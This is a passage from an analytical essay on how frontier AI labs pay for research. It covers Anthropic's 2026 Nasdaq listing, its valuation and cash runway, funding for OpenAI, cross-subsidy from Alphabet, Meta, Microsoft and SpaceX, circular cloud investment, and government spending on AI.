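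But $100,000 is a small sum for a company of that size. It buys about 80 premium seats for a year on Anthropic's team plan, at $100 a month each. Fried reports that the Fortune 500 customers above the $100,000 threshold spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with $20 billion in yearly expenses would pay Anthropic less than $20 million a year. Optimists conclude that most of the growth is still to come. The low share also means that these companies have barely begun to reorganise around AI, and that a lab can earn tens of billions of dollars from them before they do.

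The dispute is partly about how to measure adoption, and both measures raise problems for the funding argument. AI is spreading slowly among firms, but Anthropic's sales still grew about 13-fold in a year, so sales can grow quickly before AI spreads widely among firms. If adoption is measured in dollars instead, it rises with sales almost by definition, but by that measure it has been very fast.

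The argument is stronger when applied to the next stage of growth. Anthropic earned its first $35 billion a year largely from customers who were ready to buy, many of them for coding, where programmers can test what a model produces. To support a $100 billion compute bill, it would need about five times that revenue. The developer example suggests that coding might supply this for one lab under favourable assumptions, but probably not for two. After that, a lab would need other professions to spend on AI the way software teams already do.

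## Investors' money as a bet on later adoption

If other professions take years to spend on AI the way software teams do, a lab can sell shares in the meantime. It owes no interest or repayment, and the buyers get part of whatever it later earns. The lab can therefore survive a year's delay in sales that might bankrupt it if it had borrowed the same sum.

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it received about $79.4 billion for roughly 956 million new shares, according to Hindustan Times. Those shares made up about a twentieth of the company, counting shares promised to staff. The money was enough to pay for two years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending.

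The lab still depends on expected sales, because they determine the share price. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each. CNA's *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* reports that Morningstar's estimates of a share's value range from $25 to $188, depending on future growth and profit. At $25, Anthropic would have had to issue more than three times as many shares to raise the same sum. If buyers doubted that the profits would ever come, they might not offer a price the existing owners would accept.

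### Anthropic's valuation since September 2025

| Date | Event | Valuation ($ billion) | Run rate ($ billion) | Valuation per dollar of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Private round | 183 | 5.6 | 33 |
| February 2026 | Private round, $30 billion raised | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 | Private round, $65 billion raised | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026 | Listing, $81.3 billion raised | about 1,500 | 80 | 19 |

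The February and May run rates come from PitchBook, and the November one is Sacra's estimate for the end of October. The first run rate is four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts at $1.4 billion.

The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes share options and stock that Anthropic has promised its employees but not yet handed over. Counting only existing shares, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The diluted figure is better for judging what investors expect, because the promised shares will also have a claim on profits.

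Anthropic's valuation rose eightfold in 14 months, but its revenue run rate rose about fourteenfold, and investors paid less for each dollar of sales at every step. This suggests that sales growth drove the valuation, but the evidence is mild because valuations tend to fall relative to sales as any young company grows.

The listing was the largest on record. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's offering grew from a planned 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each to about 980 million at $83, with existing shareholders selling a small part. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Some of that money will come back to them as payment for chips and computing.

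Investors put about $200 billion into Anthropic in 2026, six times what customers paid it in the first nine months of the year.

### OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June it filed confidentially for a listing. In September, investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion for its next round, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. Talks moved to $1.4 trillion and then to $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise* reports that the company attributed the delay to its focus on AI safety.

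OpenAI had wanted about $30 billion from the round. By mid-November it had raised $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in CoinGape's *OpenAI Secures $15B Funding at $1.25T Valuation Amid Anthropic IPO Buzz*.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, carried by Hindustan Times, 2026). According to the article, investors had grown more concerned about the company's finances, and its computing commitments came to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. In February, OpenAI had told investors it planned to spend $600 billion.

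Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, or $25 for each dollar of its revenue run rate, compared with $19 for Anthropic. Part of the gap comes from the two companies' different accounting for cloud sales. Even so, OpenAI's larger losses have not lowered its valuation as much as one might expect.

### What $1.5 trillion implies for 2030

A valuation can be turned around to show the sales that would justify it. Let *V* be the value today and *r* the yearly return that investors require, also called the discount rate. *m* is the share of revenue the company keeps as profit after tax, and *M* is the price-to-earnings multiple, the number of years' profit that buyers will pay for the company in 2030. The revenue required in 2030 is then:

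$$R_{2030}=\frac{V\,(1+r)^4}{m\,M}$$

PitchBook uses a 12% return for Anthropic. At that rate, $1.5 trillion has to grow to about $2.36 trillion in four years. If buyers in 2030 pay 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic must make $94 billion in profit that year. At a 25% profit margin, about that of a very profitable software company, it needs $378 billion in revenue.

The revenue Anthropic would need in 2030 depends heavily on the multiple of expected profit at which it is valued. According to CNA, the 25 most richly valued companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the exchange, trade at a median of 38 times expected profit, while the rest trade at 18 times. The table gives that revenue, in billions of dollars, at each multiple.

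| Price-to-earnings multiple in 2030 | Profit margin 20% | Profit margin 25% | Profit margin 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 656 | 525 | 437 |
| 25 | 472 | 378 | 315 |
| 38 | 311 | 248 | 207 |

In June, PitchBook made a similar calculation for the earlier $965 billion valuation and got $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. With a 25% margin and a multiple of 25, the formula above gives only $243 billion. PitchBook's figure is higher mainly because PitchBook assumes the company's cash flow will grow only 3% a year after 2030. With a 12% required return, that makes the company worth about 11 times its yearly cash flow. Using a multiple of 25 means assuming that buyers in 2030 will still expect fast growth.

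Scaling PitchBook's method up to Anthropic's listing price of $1.5 trillion gives a required revenue of $540 billion to $700 billion. PitchBook's most optimistic scenario in June put revenue at $400 billion to $500 billion and Anthropic's value at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, so the listing price was in the upper half of that range. That scenario also needed Anthropic to keep at least 55% of its revenue after paying for all of its compute, but it kept 42% in the third quarter.

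To reach the middle case of $378 billion, sales would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year from the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. Morningstar's central estimate of $92 a share assumes about the same pace, with revenue growing nearly sevenfold in five years. Anthropic has grown far faster than that, but $378 billion is more than the $300 billion a year that AI coding might be worth across high-wage countries in the earlier example. Unless share buyers in 2030 pay the highest multiples, the listing price depends on customers well beyond programming.

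A 25% profit after tax, or about 32% before American federal tax, would also leave a smaller share of revenue for research. Serving, partner fees and marketing took 35% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share stays the same, 33% remains for research compute, staff and everything else, compared with 70% in that half-year. In dollars, this spending could still grow from about $23 billion a year to $125 billion, or 1.5-fold a year. In the funding illustration, however, a lab's research compute bill grows 3.8-fold a year. A lab can't increase that bill so fast and also deliver those profits by 2030 unless sales far exceed the middle case.

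Investors can be quite patient about timing. At a 12% required return, receiving the same profits a year late lowers the company's value today by about 11%, and receiving them two years late lowers it by about 20%. Slow early adoption would therefore do little harm to the share price if shareholders were sure that customers would come. But they cannot easily tell a delay from a failure, and Morningstar's wide range shows how much they would change their minds if they suspected failure.

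### How long the cash would last

The listing and the private placement raised Anthropic's cash from $131.8 billion at the end of September to about $237 billion. If Anthropic lost every customer, that cash would pay for its five largest compute contracts, at $103 billion a year, for 2.3 years.

Different assumptions change this runway by more than a year:

| Assumption | Runway with no customers (years) |
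|---|---|
| Five contracts at $103 billion a year | 2.3 |
| The same, plus $11 billion a year for staff and other costs | 2.1 |
| Five contracts, but only $70.7 billion due in the first year | 2.6 |
| Five contracts, with SpaceXAI's ended | up to 3.6 |

The banks that sold the shares also had an option to buy more, which brings the total raised to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The extra $12 billion or so covers another six weeks of spending.

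The calculation leaves out:

- the smaller contracts, later chip deliveries and lease interest that the earlier stress test also omitted, which shorten the runway;
- interest earned on the cash, and any rent from chips that Anthropic lets to others, which lengthen it;
- staff, who hold much of their pay in shares and might leave a company that had lost all its customers;
- new orders, since a lab that expected to run out of money in two years would stop ordering compute now.

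The last of these probably matters most, but a lab without customers could still do a lot of research in those two years. If it used all of the contracted compute for research, its research spending would be nearly four times the third-quarter rate, assuming about two-thirds of that quarter's compute went to research. By the capability equation given earlier, the extra compute would add about 9 ECI points over 2.3 years, and methods improving threefold a year would add about 16 more. Together, that is 11 points a year, roughly three-quarters of the recent pace, until the money runs out.

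This is generous, because suppliers will deliver the chips gradually. It still shows that, with its present cash, Anthropic can go two or three years before the need for revenue constrains it much. Cirrone and Chu (2026) similarly say in *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the offering alone covers the first year of compute costs, and that larger contracts Anthropic can't cancel follow.

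OpenAI has less financial leeway. It held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter. If its $750 billion of commitments were spread evenly over the four years to 2030, that cash would last about eight months without revenue from customers. It would probably last longer, because spending is likely to be lower in the early years.

### When share prices fall

Investors who fund a lab because they expect later sales can also change their minds long before those sales are due. Technology shares fell sharply in the weeks around Anthropic's listing. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

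Investors were worried that spending on AI had outrun the returns, but they had other reasons to sell. Bond yields were rising, and Democrats, whom investors expected to restrain data centres, won Congress in the midterm elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal in November and later returned. The fall therefore wasn't a simple measure of how fast investors expected AI to spread.

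The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers estimated Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances, they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. On 5 November the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4%, and the valuation under discussion moved to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Anthropic still sold more shares than planned, at a price above its range. OpenAI, which was losing more money, got half of what it had sought.

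The sell-off made raising money more expensive for both labs, but both could still do it. Neither needed the money urgently, and OpenAI's smaller round probably did not reduce its research this year. A fall that lasted until 2028 would be harder to withstand, because both companies will owe far more for compute by then.

A slump can also affect labs through their suppliers. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had revenue of $3.66 billion and a net loss of $709 million in the third quarter, and plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion this year. It can invest that much only while others lend to it or buy its shares. If they stopped, the data centres a lab had counted on could be late or never built, even if the lab itself had plenty of cash.

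Anthropic's own share price has since moved too much to be a precise measure of expected adoption. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, traded around $80.50 on 25 November and reached a record close of $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). No one's view of how fast law firms or hospitals will take up AI could reasonably have risen by half in eight days. Some buyers, such as index funds, don't act on such a view at all. They must buy the stock when it joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which the bank JPMorgan expects to bring in more than $12 billion.

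### A bet on winning the race

Investors might instead be betting on an outcome that doesn't depend on wide adoption today. If one lab reaches recursive self-improvement well before its rivals, it might come to own much of a far larger economy, and even a small chance of that could be worth a great deal to its investors.

Suppose the winner would be worth $20 trillion in 2030, about four times Apple's value today. At a 12% discount rate, that is $12.7 trillion now. If investors give Anthropic a 5% chance of winning, that chance is worth about $640 billion, or more than 40% of the listing valuation. Ordinary sales would have to justify only the remaining $860 billion or so, which cuts the revenue needed in 2030 from $378 billion to about $218 billion. An investor who expects the higher revenue could pay the same share price as one who expects the lower revenue plus a 5% chance of winning,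 so we can't infer from the valuation which view investors hold.

Even in the race story, a company worth $20 trillion must earn its profits from customers, but those customers might not have to adopt AI. If a lab used its systems to design drugs or batteries and sold those, its buyers wouldn't have to change how they work. The slow work of reorganising a hospital or a bank around AI would then be much less of an obstacle, although factories, clinical trials and regulators would still be obstacles.

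Anthropic's prospectus gives investors both stories. Mowshowitz, who read it in full, says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In the same document, Anthropic also predicts that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the value of companies like Anthropic depends on the technology's continued spread. The article also quotes Wharton professor David Hsu as saying that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". A prospectus contains what a company wants to tell buyers and what its lawyers want on record, so it can't show which story persuaded investors.

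Investors' reactions to news are better evidence. Prospective buyers cut their estimates by at least a quarter after Anthropic briefed them on its finances. When the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's flat sales, futures on the Nasdaq-100 fell more than 2%, Nvidia nearly 5% and Anthropic's shares about 3%. Investors who mainly want a stake in the AI race should care less about one company's sales over two months. But the Journal blamed the poor sales largely on a model that disappointed users, and a weak model also suggests that its maker is falling behind, so those investors may have reacted the same way.

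*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses bond-market interest rates to judge whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, as do people who expect AI to kill everyone. If many people held either belief, they would lend less, and long-term interest rates, after inflation, would rise. Those rates were low in early 2023, so the paper concludes that markets either did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades or were wrong.

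*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) later tested shorter periods, using American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, that would mean investors had come to see extreme outcomes or fast growth as less likely, the opposite of what the race story requires.

Both results predate the models of 2026 and concern the whole economy. A few wealthy funds that believe in the race could fund a lab without moving the bond market. Yields were rising by autumn 2026, as the theory predicts, but heavy borrowing to build data centres would also push them up. I think the evidence favours the view that most shareholders are paying for sales, and that the race adds an amount to the price that nobody can determine.

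### What shareholders can demand

Even shareholders who care only about sales have little power to make Anthropic pursue them. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though the founders own only about 10% of Anthropic. A Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold nonvoting shares. People who bought shares on the Nasdaq can vote, but they can't outvote the founders.

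Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits with the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If the founders wanted to put more compute into research and serve fewer customers, shareholders could object but could not replace the board. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

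Founder control allows a lab to neglect sales, but the founders have a strong personal reason to care about the share price. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

Shareholders can also sell. If the share price falls, Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised, but its next funding round becomes more expensive and the shares it pays staff are worth less. With enough cash for two years or more, the founders can ignore that pressure for a time, but they lose that freedom as the cash runs down.

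Lenders would have more influence over a lab than shareholders do, because they can write conditions into a loan without needing a vote. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and to borrow at some point, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The notes that may pay for some of Anthropic's Broadcom leases already carry such conditions, with a higher interest rate if revenue falls short. As a lab raises more of its money through debt instead of shares, its founders' votes do less to protect its research when sales are slow.

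## Research paid for by advertising and cloud profits

A lab inside a larger company may not need its own shareholders or lenders. Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, run by Meta, can both draw on businesses that made large profits long before either parent company sold an AI model. In this arrangement, called cross-subsidy, one business's profits pay for AI research in another. If those profits are large enough, research can continue however slowly people adopt AI.

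### What the parent companies earn and build

Cash is a better guide than profit to how much a company can build, because accountants calculate profit by spreading the cost of a chip or a building over the years of its use. Cash from operations is what customers pay minus everyday costs such as wages and electricity. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. A company can use it to repay debt, reward shareholders or save.

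| $ billion, July–September 2026 | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 | 92.3 |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| Capital spending | −51.4 | −34.9 | −39.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** | **−2.1** | **18.6** |
| Cash from operations at this pace for a year | 169 | 131 | 232 |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | 195–205 | 135–145 | about 170 |
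| Revenue that does not depend on selling AI | 82.0 (64%) | 63.1 (98%) | at most 59.1 (64%) |

Meta's cash figures come from the company itself (Meta, 2026), and its advertising revenue comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Alphabet's numbers come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), and its plan for the year comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and the capital spending it paid in cash comes from 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Cash from operations at Alphabet and Microsoft is free cash flow plus capital spending paid in cash.

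The last row counts only advertising at Alphabet and Meta. At Microsoft it counts everything except the cloud business Azure, a generous count because some office software subscriptions now include AI. The yearly pace is four times the quarterly figure, which is probably too low for the advertising companies. Meta, for example, expects revenue of $73–76 billion in the last three months of the year.

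Alphabet and Meta have the most money from outside AI, but both spent more than they took in. Microsoft had cash left over, although its growth depends heavily on customers who want AI.

### Meta: advertisers pay for the research

Meta comes closest to funding its AI research entirely from another business, advertising. All of its other revenue came to about $1.5 billion in the quarter, so direct sales of its AI products can't have exceeded that. The shops and carmakers that buy its ads don't need to use AI. In the same quarter, Meta launched what it calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder.

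Meta has also shown that it will fund a product without many customers. It expects Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, after a larger loss in 2025. Next year it plans to cut the loss to about $15 billion and move investment elsewhere, mainly to AI. A parent company can therefore fund a money-losing project for years, though it may still eventually stop.

Anthropic's research compute cost an estimated $26 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Meta's cash from operations is five times that, so Meta could run a research programme of Anthropic's size on advertising money alone. But in the earlier illustration the research bill grows 3.8-fold a year, while Meta's revenue is growing 26%. If Meta's cash grew as fast as its revenue and all of it went to research, the bill would exceed the cash after about a year and a half. If the bill only doubled each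 year, that would take about three and a half years.

Part of Meta's capital spending goes to its existing business, where AI systems choose what people see in Facebook and Instagram. Meta credits these systems with stronger engagement and better-performing advertisements. It showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. This use of AI avoids most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps daily do not have to reorganise anything when a feed changes. Meta does not say how much of its $135–145 billion goes to feeds and advertisements and how much to training models that it hopes to sell, but it says the models will take longer to pay off.

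Meta's advertising money no longer covers its planned spending. On 26 October the company announced that it would raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, about two-thirds of a year's capital spending. According to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), the third quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow in over a decade, and the company has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, more than six years of cash from operations at the current rate.

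Asianet Newsable's *Meta Launches $35B Stock Offering, Plans Another $60B Program In 2027* (2026) divides the raise into $22.5 billion of ordinary shares, about $12.5 billion of preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones, and up to $60 billion of stock that Meta would sell gradually on the market in 2027. Meta used forward sales for the $22.5 billion, which fix the terms now but bring in cash only when the company settles them, by November 2027.

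Once Meta sells shares to pay for chips, it, like Anthropic, needs investors to believe in its future profits. But Meta's shareholders also own a very profitable advertising business, so they risk less if AI sells slowly.

### Google: advertising plus AI customers

Google's advertising revenue was $82 billion in the quarter, $63.4 billion of it from search. That business is still growing, but not quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier, compared with 11% over the first nine months, while each click cost advertisers 4% more.

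Google's cloud business grew far faster. Its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud now makes up 27% of Alphabet's operating profit and accounted for about four-fifths of that profit's increase over the past year. Alphabet's management attributes the growth to demand for AI from businesses, as well as to ordinary cloud services and sales of its TPU chips. Some of the buyers, including Anthropic, have models that compete with Google's.

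Advertising pays for most of what Alphabet does today, and other companies' demand for AI drives most of its growth. Google DeepMind therefore depends less on its own sales than Anthropic does. If businesses prefer Claude to Gemini, Google still earns money by renting chips to Anthropic.

Even so, Alphabet is spending more cash than its business brings in. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that this was its second quarter in a row of negative free cash flow and that analysts expect the shortfall to last until the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the quarter and sold $12.4 billion in shares. The total is more than four times the quarter's shortfall, so the company was preparing for larger bills. It expects capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027, and Rijo puts its commitments at $1.08 trillion, some running past 2031.

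### Microsoft and Amazon: cloud profits that need AI demand

Microsoft paid for its data centres from its own cash, and its free cash flow was about $10 billion more than analysts expected. This was partly because suppliers delivered some capacity late, which kept capital spending, including leased equipment, to $45.2 billion, about $5 billion below Microsoft's forecast. Microsoft would still have had cash left over if everything had arrived on time.

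The surplus depends on AI customers, however. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, an increase that accounts for almost three-quarters of Microsoft's growth over the year. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* reports that revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22% and Xbox revenue fell 2%, while search and advertising grew 10%. If companies lost interest in AI, Microsoft would keep a large software business but lose the part that justifies spending $170 billion a year.

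Microsoft also supports frontier research through its stake in OpenAI, and its returns on that stake depend on OpenAI's customers. The stake reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and raised it by $0.2 billion a year later, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

Of the three companies, Amazon has strained its finances the most. In the year to September, its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, but its capital spending exceeded that by $42.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026). It plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. Its cloud arm, AWS, brings in 23% of revenue and 63% of operating profit, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), so Amazon's retail business could not fund spending on this scale by itself.

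Much of AWS's revenue still comes from ordinary computing. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that in July Amazon put its AI cloud revenue at more than $25 billion a year, while AWS brings in $184 billion a year at its current rate. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and he is building capacity for customers AWS does not yet have.

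### How shareholders reacted

The four companies reported results within nine days of each other in October, and their share prices did not always fall when spending rose. Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $130 billion to $135 billion, and its shares rose almost 6% in after-hours trading, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). They fell about 1.4% when Meta announced the share sale five days later.

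Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan but warned of much higher spending in 2027, and its shares fell 8% to 11% that evening. Amazon's shares fell 7%, although it only repeated the spending plan it had raised in July. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) attributes the drop partly to worry about how much cash Amazon was using. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast, and its shares rose about 3%.

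These moves are a poor test of whether shareholders will tolerate the spending, because Alphabet and Amazon also missed analysts' profit forecasts, while Meta and Microsoft beat them. Alphabet missed partly because the value of its investments fell by $8.7 billion, which TheWrap attributes to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX.

Borrowing costs are more consistent. By late October, insuring Meta's debt against default cost more than ever, and Amazon's quarterly interest bill had more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion.

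Meta's shareholders can do little about its spending. The new Class C shares, due in January, carry no votes, and Meta's board says it is creating them partly to keep Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, in charge. Like Anthropic's founders, he can keep funding research that other owners dislike as long as someone will buy the shares.

### SpaceX pays for xAI by renting out chips

Elon Musk's AI company xAI also gained a rich parent when it merged with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) puts the deal at $1.25 trillion. The satellite internet service Starlink was supposed to finance the AI work, but its profit is too small. In the third quarter, the division that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $2.4 billion, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*.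 SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in AI that quarter.

Some of the difference comes from investors, who paid $86 billion for SpaceX shares at its June listing. SpaceX has also arranged for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion.

SpaceX's AI revenue rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion, and CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that most of it was rent for computing capacity from Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI. SpaceX's own Grok models have lagged behind competing models. A lab whose products sell poorly can therefore fund its research by renting chips to labs with stronger sales, but it can't use those chips to train its own models.

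xAI's budget now depends partly on the people who pay for Claude. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the building programme will need customers beyond the technology sector, and SpaceX's filing does not say how much revenue comes from outside it, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

### One dollar through the circle

Anthropic's ties to the three big cloud companies are the most complicated case. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more, according to the Bloomberg figures in Hindustan Times. Daily Sabah (2026) also gives a total of $33 billion for Amazon, but with $13 billion paid and $20 billion to come. Microsoft bought shares in November. All three companies supply Anthropic's compute and resell Claude,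 but they also build or sell competing models. Amazon, Google and Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $77 billion through convertible notes.

Suppose Google invests one more dollar in Anthropic. The calculations below use Anthropic's averages for 2026 and Google Cloud's third-quarter profit margin, though a buyer as large as Anthropic probably pays lower prices than other customers.

1. Google buys $1 of Anthropic's shares.
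2. Anthropic pays that $1 back to Google for compute. Supplying it costs Google about 64 cents, so Google has in effect bought $1 of shares for 64 cents.
3. Anthropic trains and runs Claude, and its customers pay it. In the third quarter it earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute.
4. Cloud companies resell about half of this and keep roughly 35 cents of each dollar they resell, or 29 cents in all.
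5. Anthropic has about $1.43 left. It can buy another dollar of compute and put 43 cents towards staff and other costs, which are slightly more than that.

By the end of step 2, Google has booked a dollar of cloud revenue, but no final customer has paid anything. That dollar of compute depends on Google's opinion of Anthropic's future, while the second, in step 5, depends on what people and firms pay to use Claude. If they paid half as much, Anthropic would have about 72 cents left after fees and could not buy the second dollar of compute without another investment.

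The circle also makes AI revenue look larger than it is. When a bank spends $1 on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records $1 of revenue and Amazon records its fee of about 35 cents. Anthropic spends about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, which the supplier also records as revenue. The bank's $1 is counted as about $1.90 of revenue across the industry.

Anthropic still accounts for a limited part of the cloud companies' growth. Its compute bill totaled $9.9 billion in the third quarter, when the three companies' cloud businesses took in $110 billion. Even if Anthropic had bought all its compute from them, it would have supplied 9% of their cloud revenue and at most a quarter of the growth in that revenue over the year. OpenAI and other labs also buy from them, so the labs' combined share is larger.

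Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. In a slump, a cloud company would lose rent from Anthropic, fees from reselling Claude and the value of its shares in Anthropic at the same time, so its support would weaken just as the lab needed it more.

### Whose customers matter

Advertising makes Google DeepMind's research partly independent of AI adoption. Alphabet's operating profit outside its cloud business was $29.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $118 billion a year. That is more than four times what Anthropic spends on research compute, so Alphabet could probably fund Google DeepMind at Anthropic's scale for years even if no business ever bought an AI model. But $118 billion is only about 60% of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Without AI customers, Alphabet would have to cancel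 much of what it is building or persuade investors to pay for it.

Research funded by cloud profits depends on other companies' customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can earn money from whichever lab sells best, and SpaceX has begun to do the same. A lab with weak sales can therefore survive on its rivals' success, so sales of Gemini or Grok are a poor guide to how long Google DeepMind or xAI can keep going. But if businesses everywhere took up AI more slowly than the cloud companies expect, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would all be short of the customers they are building for, leaving only advertising, older software and Amazon's shops to pay for the research.

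## Government money as a substitute for customers

A government can pay for AI research even when businesses are slow to use AI, because it can tax and borrow and may want the technology for war, science or prestige. It could buy models for its own use, give a lab money or guarantees, or run the research as a national project. In late 2026 the American government was mainly a customer of the labs, and a small one.

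### What governments pay for

The table compares American public money with Anthropic's sales, which came to about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

| Public money | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to sell as much | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost in 2026 | $200 million | 1 day | A frontier lab |
| Yearly public-sector sales Anthropic expected before that | Over $500 million | 3 days | A frontier lab |
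| Expected federal money for the Genesis Mission | $100 million | Half a day | Mainly researchers |
| Federal stakes in private companies | About $10 billion | 8 weeks | Mostly Intel |
| Request for autonomous warfare, 2027 | Nearly $54 billion | 9–10 months | Not settled |

*Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) gives the contract figure, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the expected sales from Anthropic's court declarations. In July 2025, the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals of up to $200 million each. The four deals together would equal less than five days of Anthropic's present sales.

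In science, money mostly flows from companies to government programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting more than $1 billion, ten times the expected federal contribution, into the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to research, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). A linked platform, National Compute, aims to pool two gigawatts of computing power by 2030 for researchers to rent, a quarter of what OpenAI has agreed to lease at a single site in Ohio.

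Foreign governments invest through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a state's savings. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has also backed OpenAI, took part. Like private investors, these funds buy shares and expect a return, so they are counting on the labs' future sales, though they may be willing to wait longer.

Chinese public investors support labs more directly, with smaller sums. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. A national AI fund set up that year has 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), equal to about six weeks of Anthropic's revenue, to spread over many companies and several years.

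### The Pentagon as a customer

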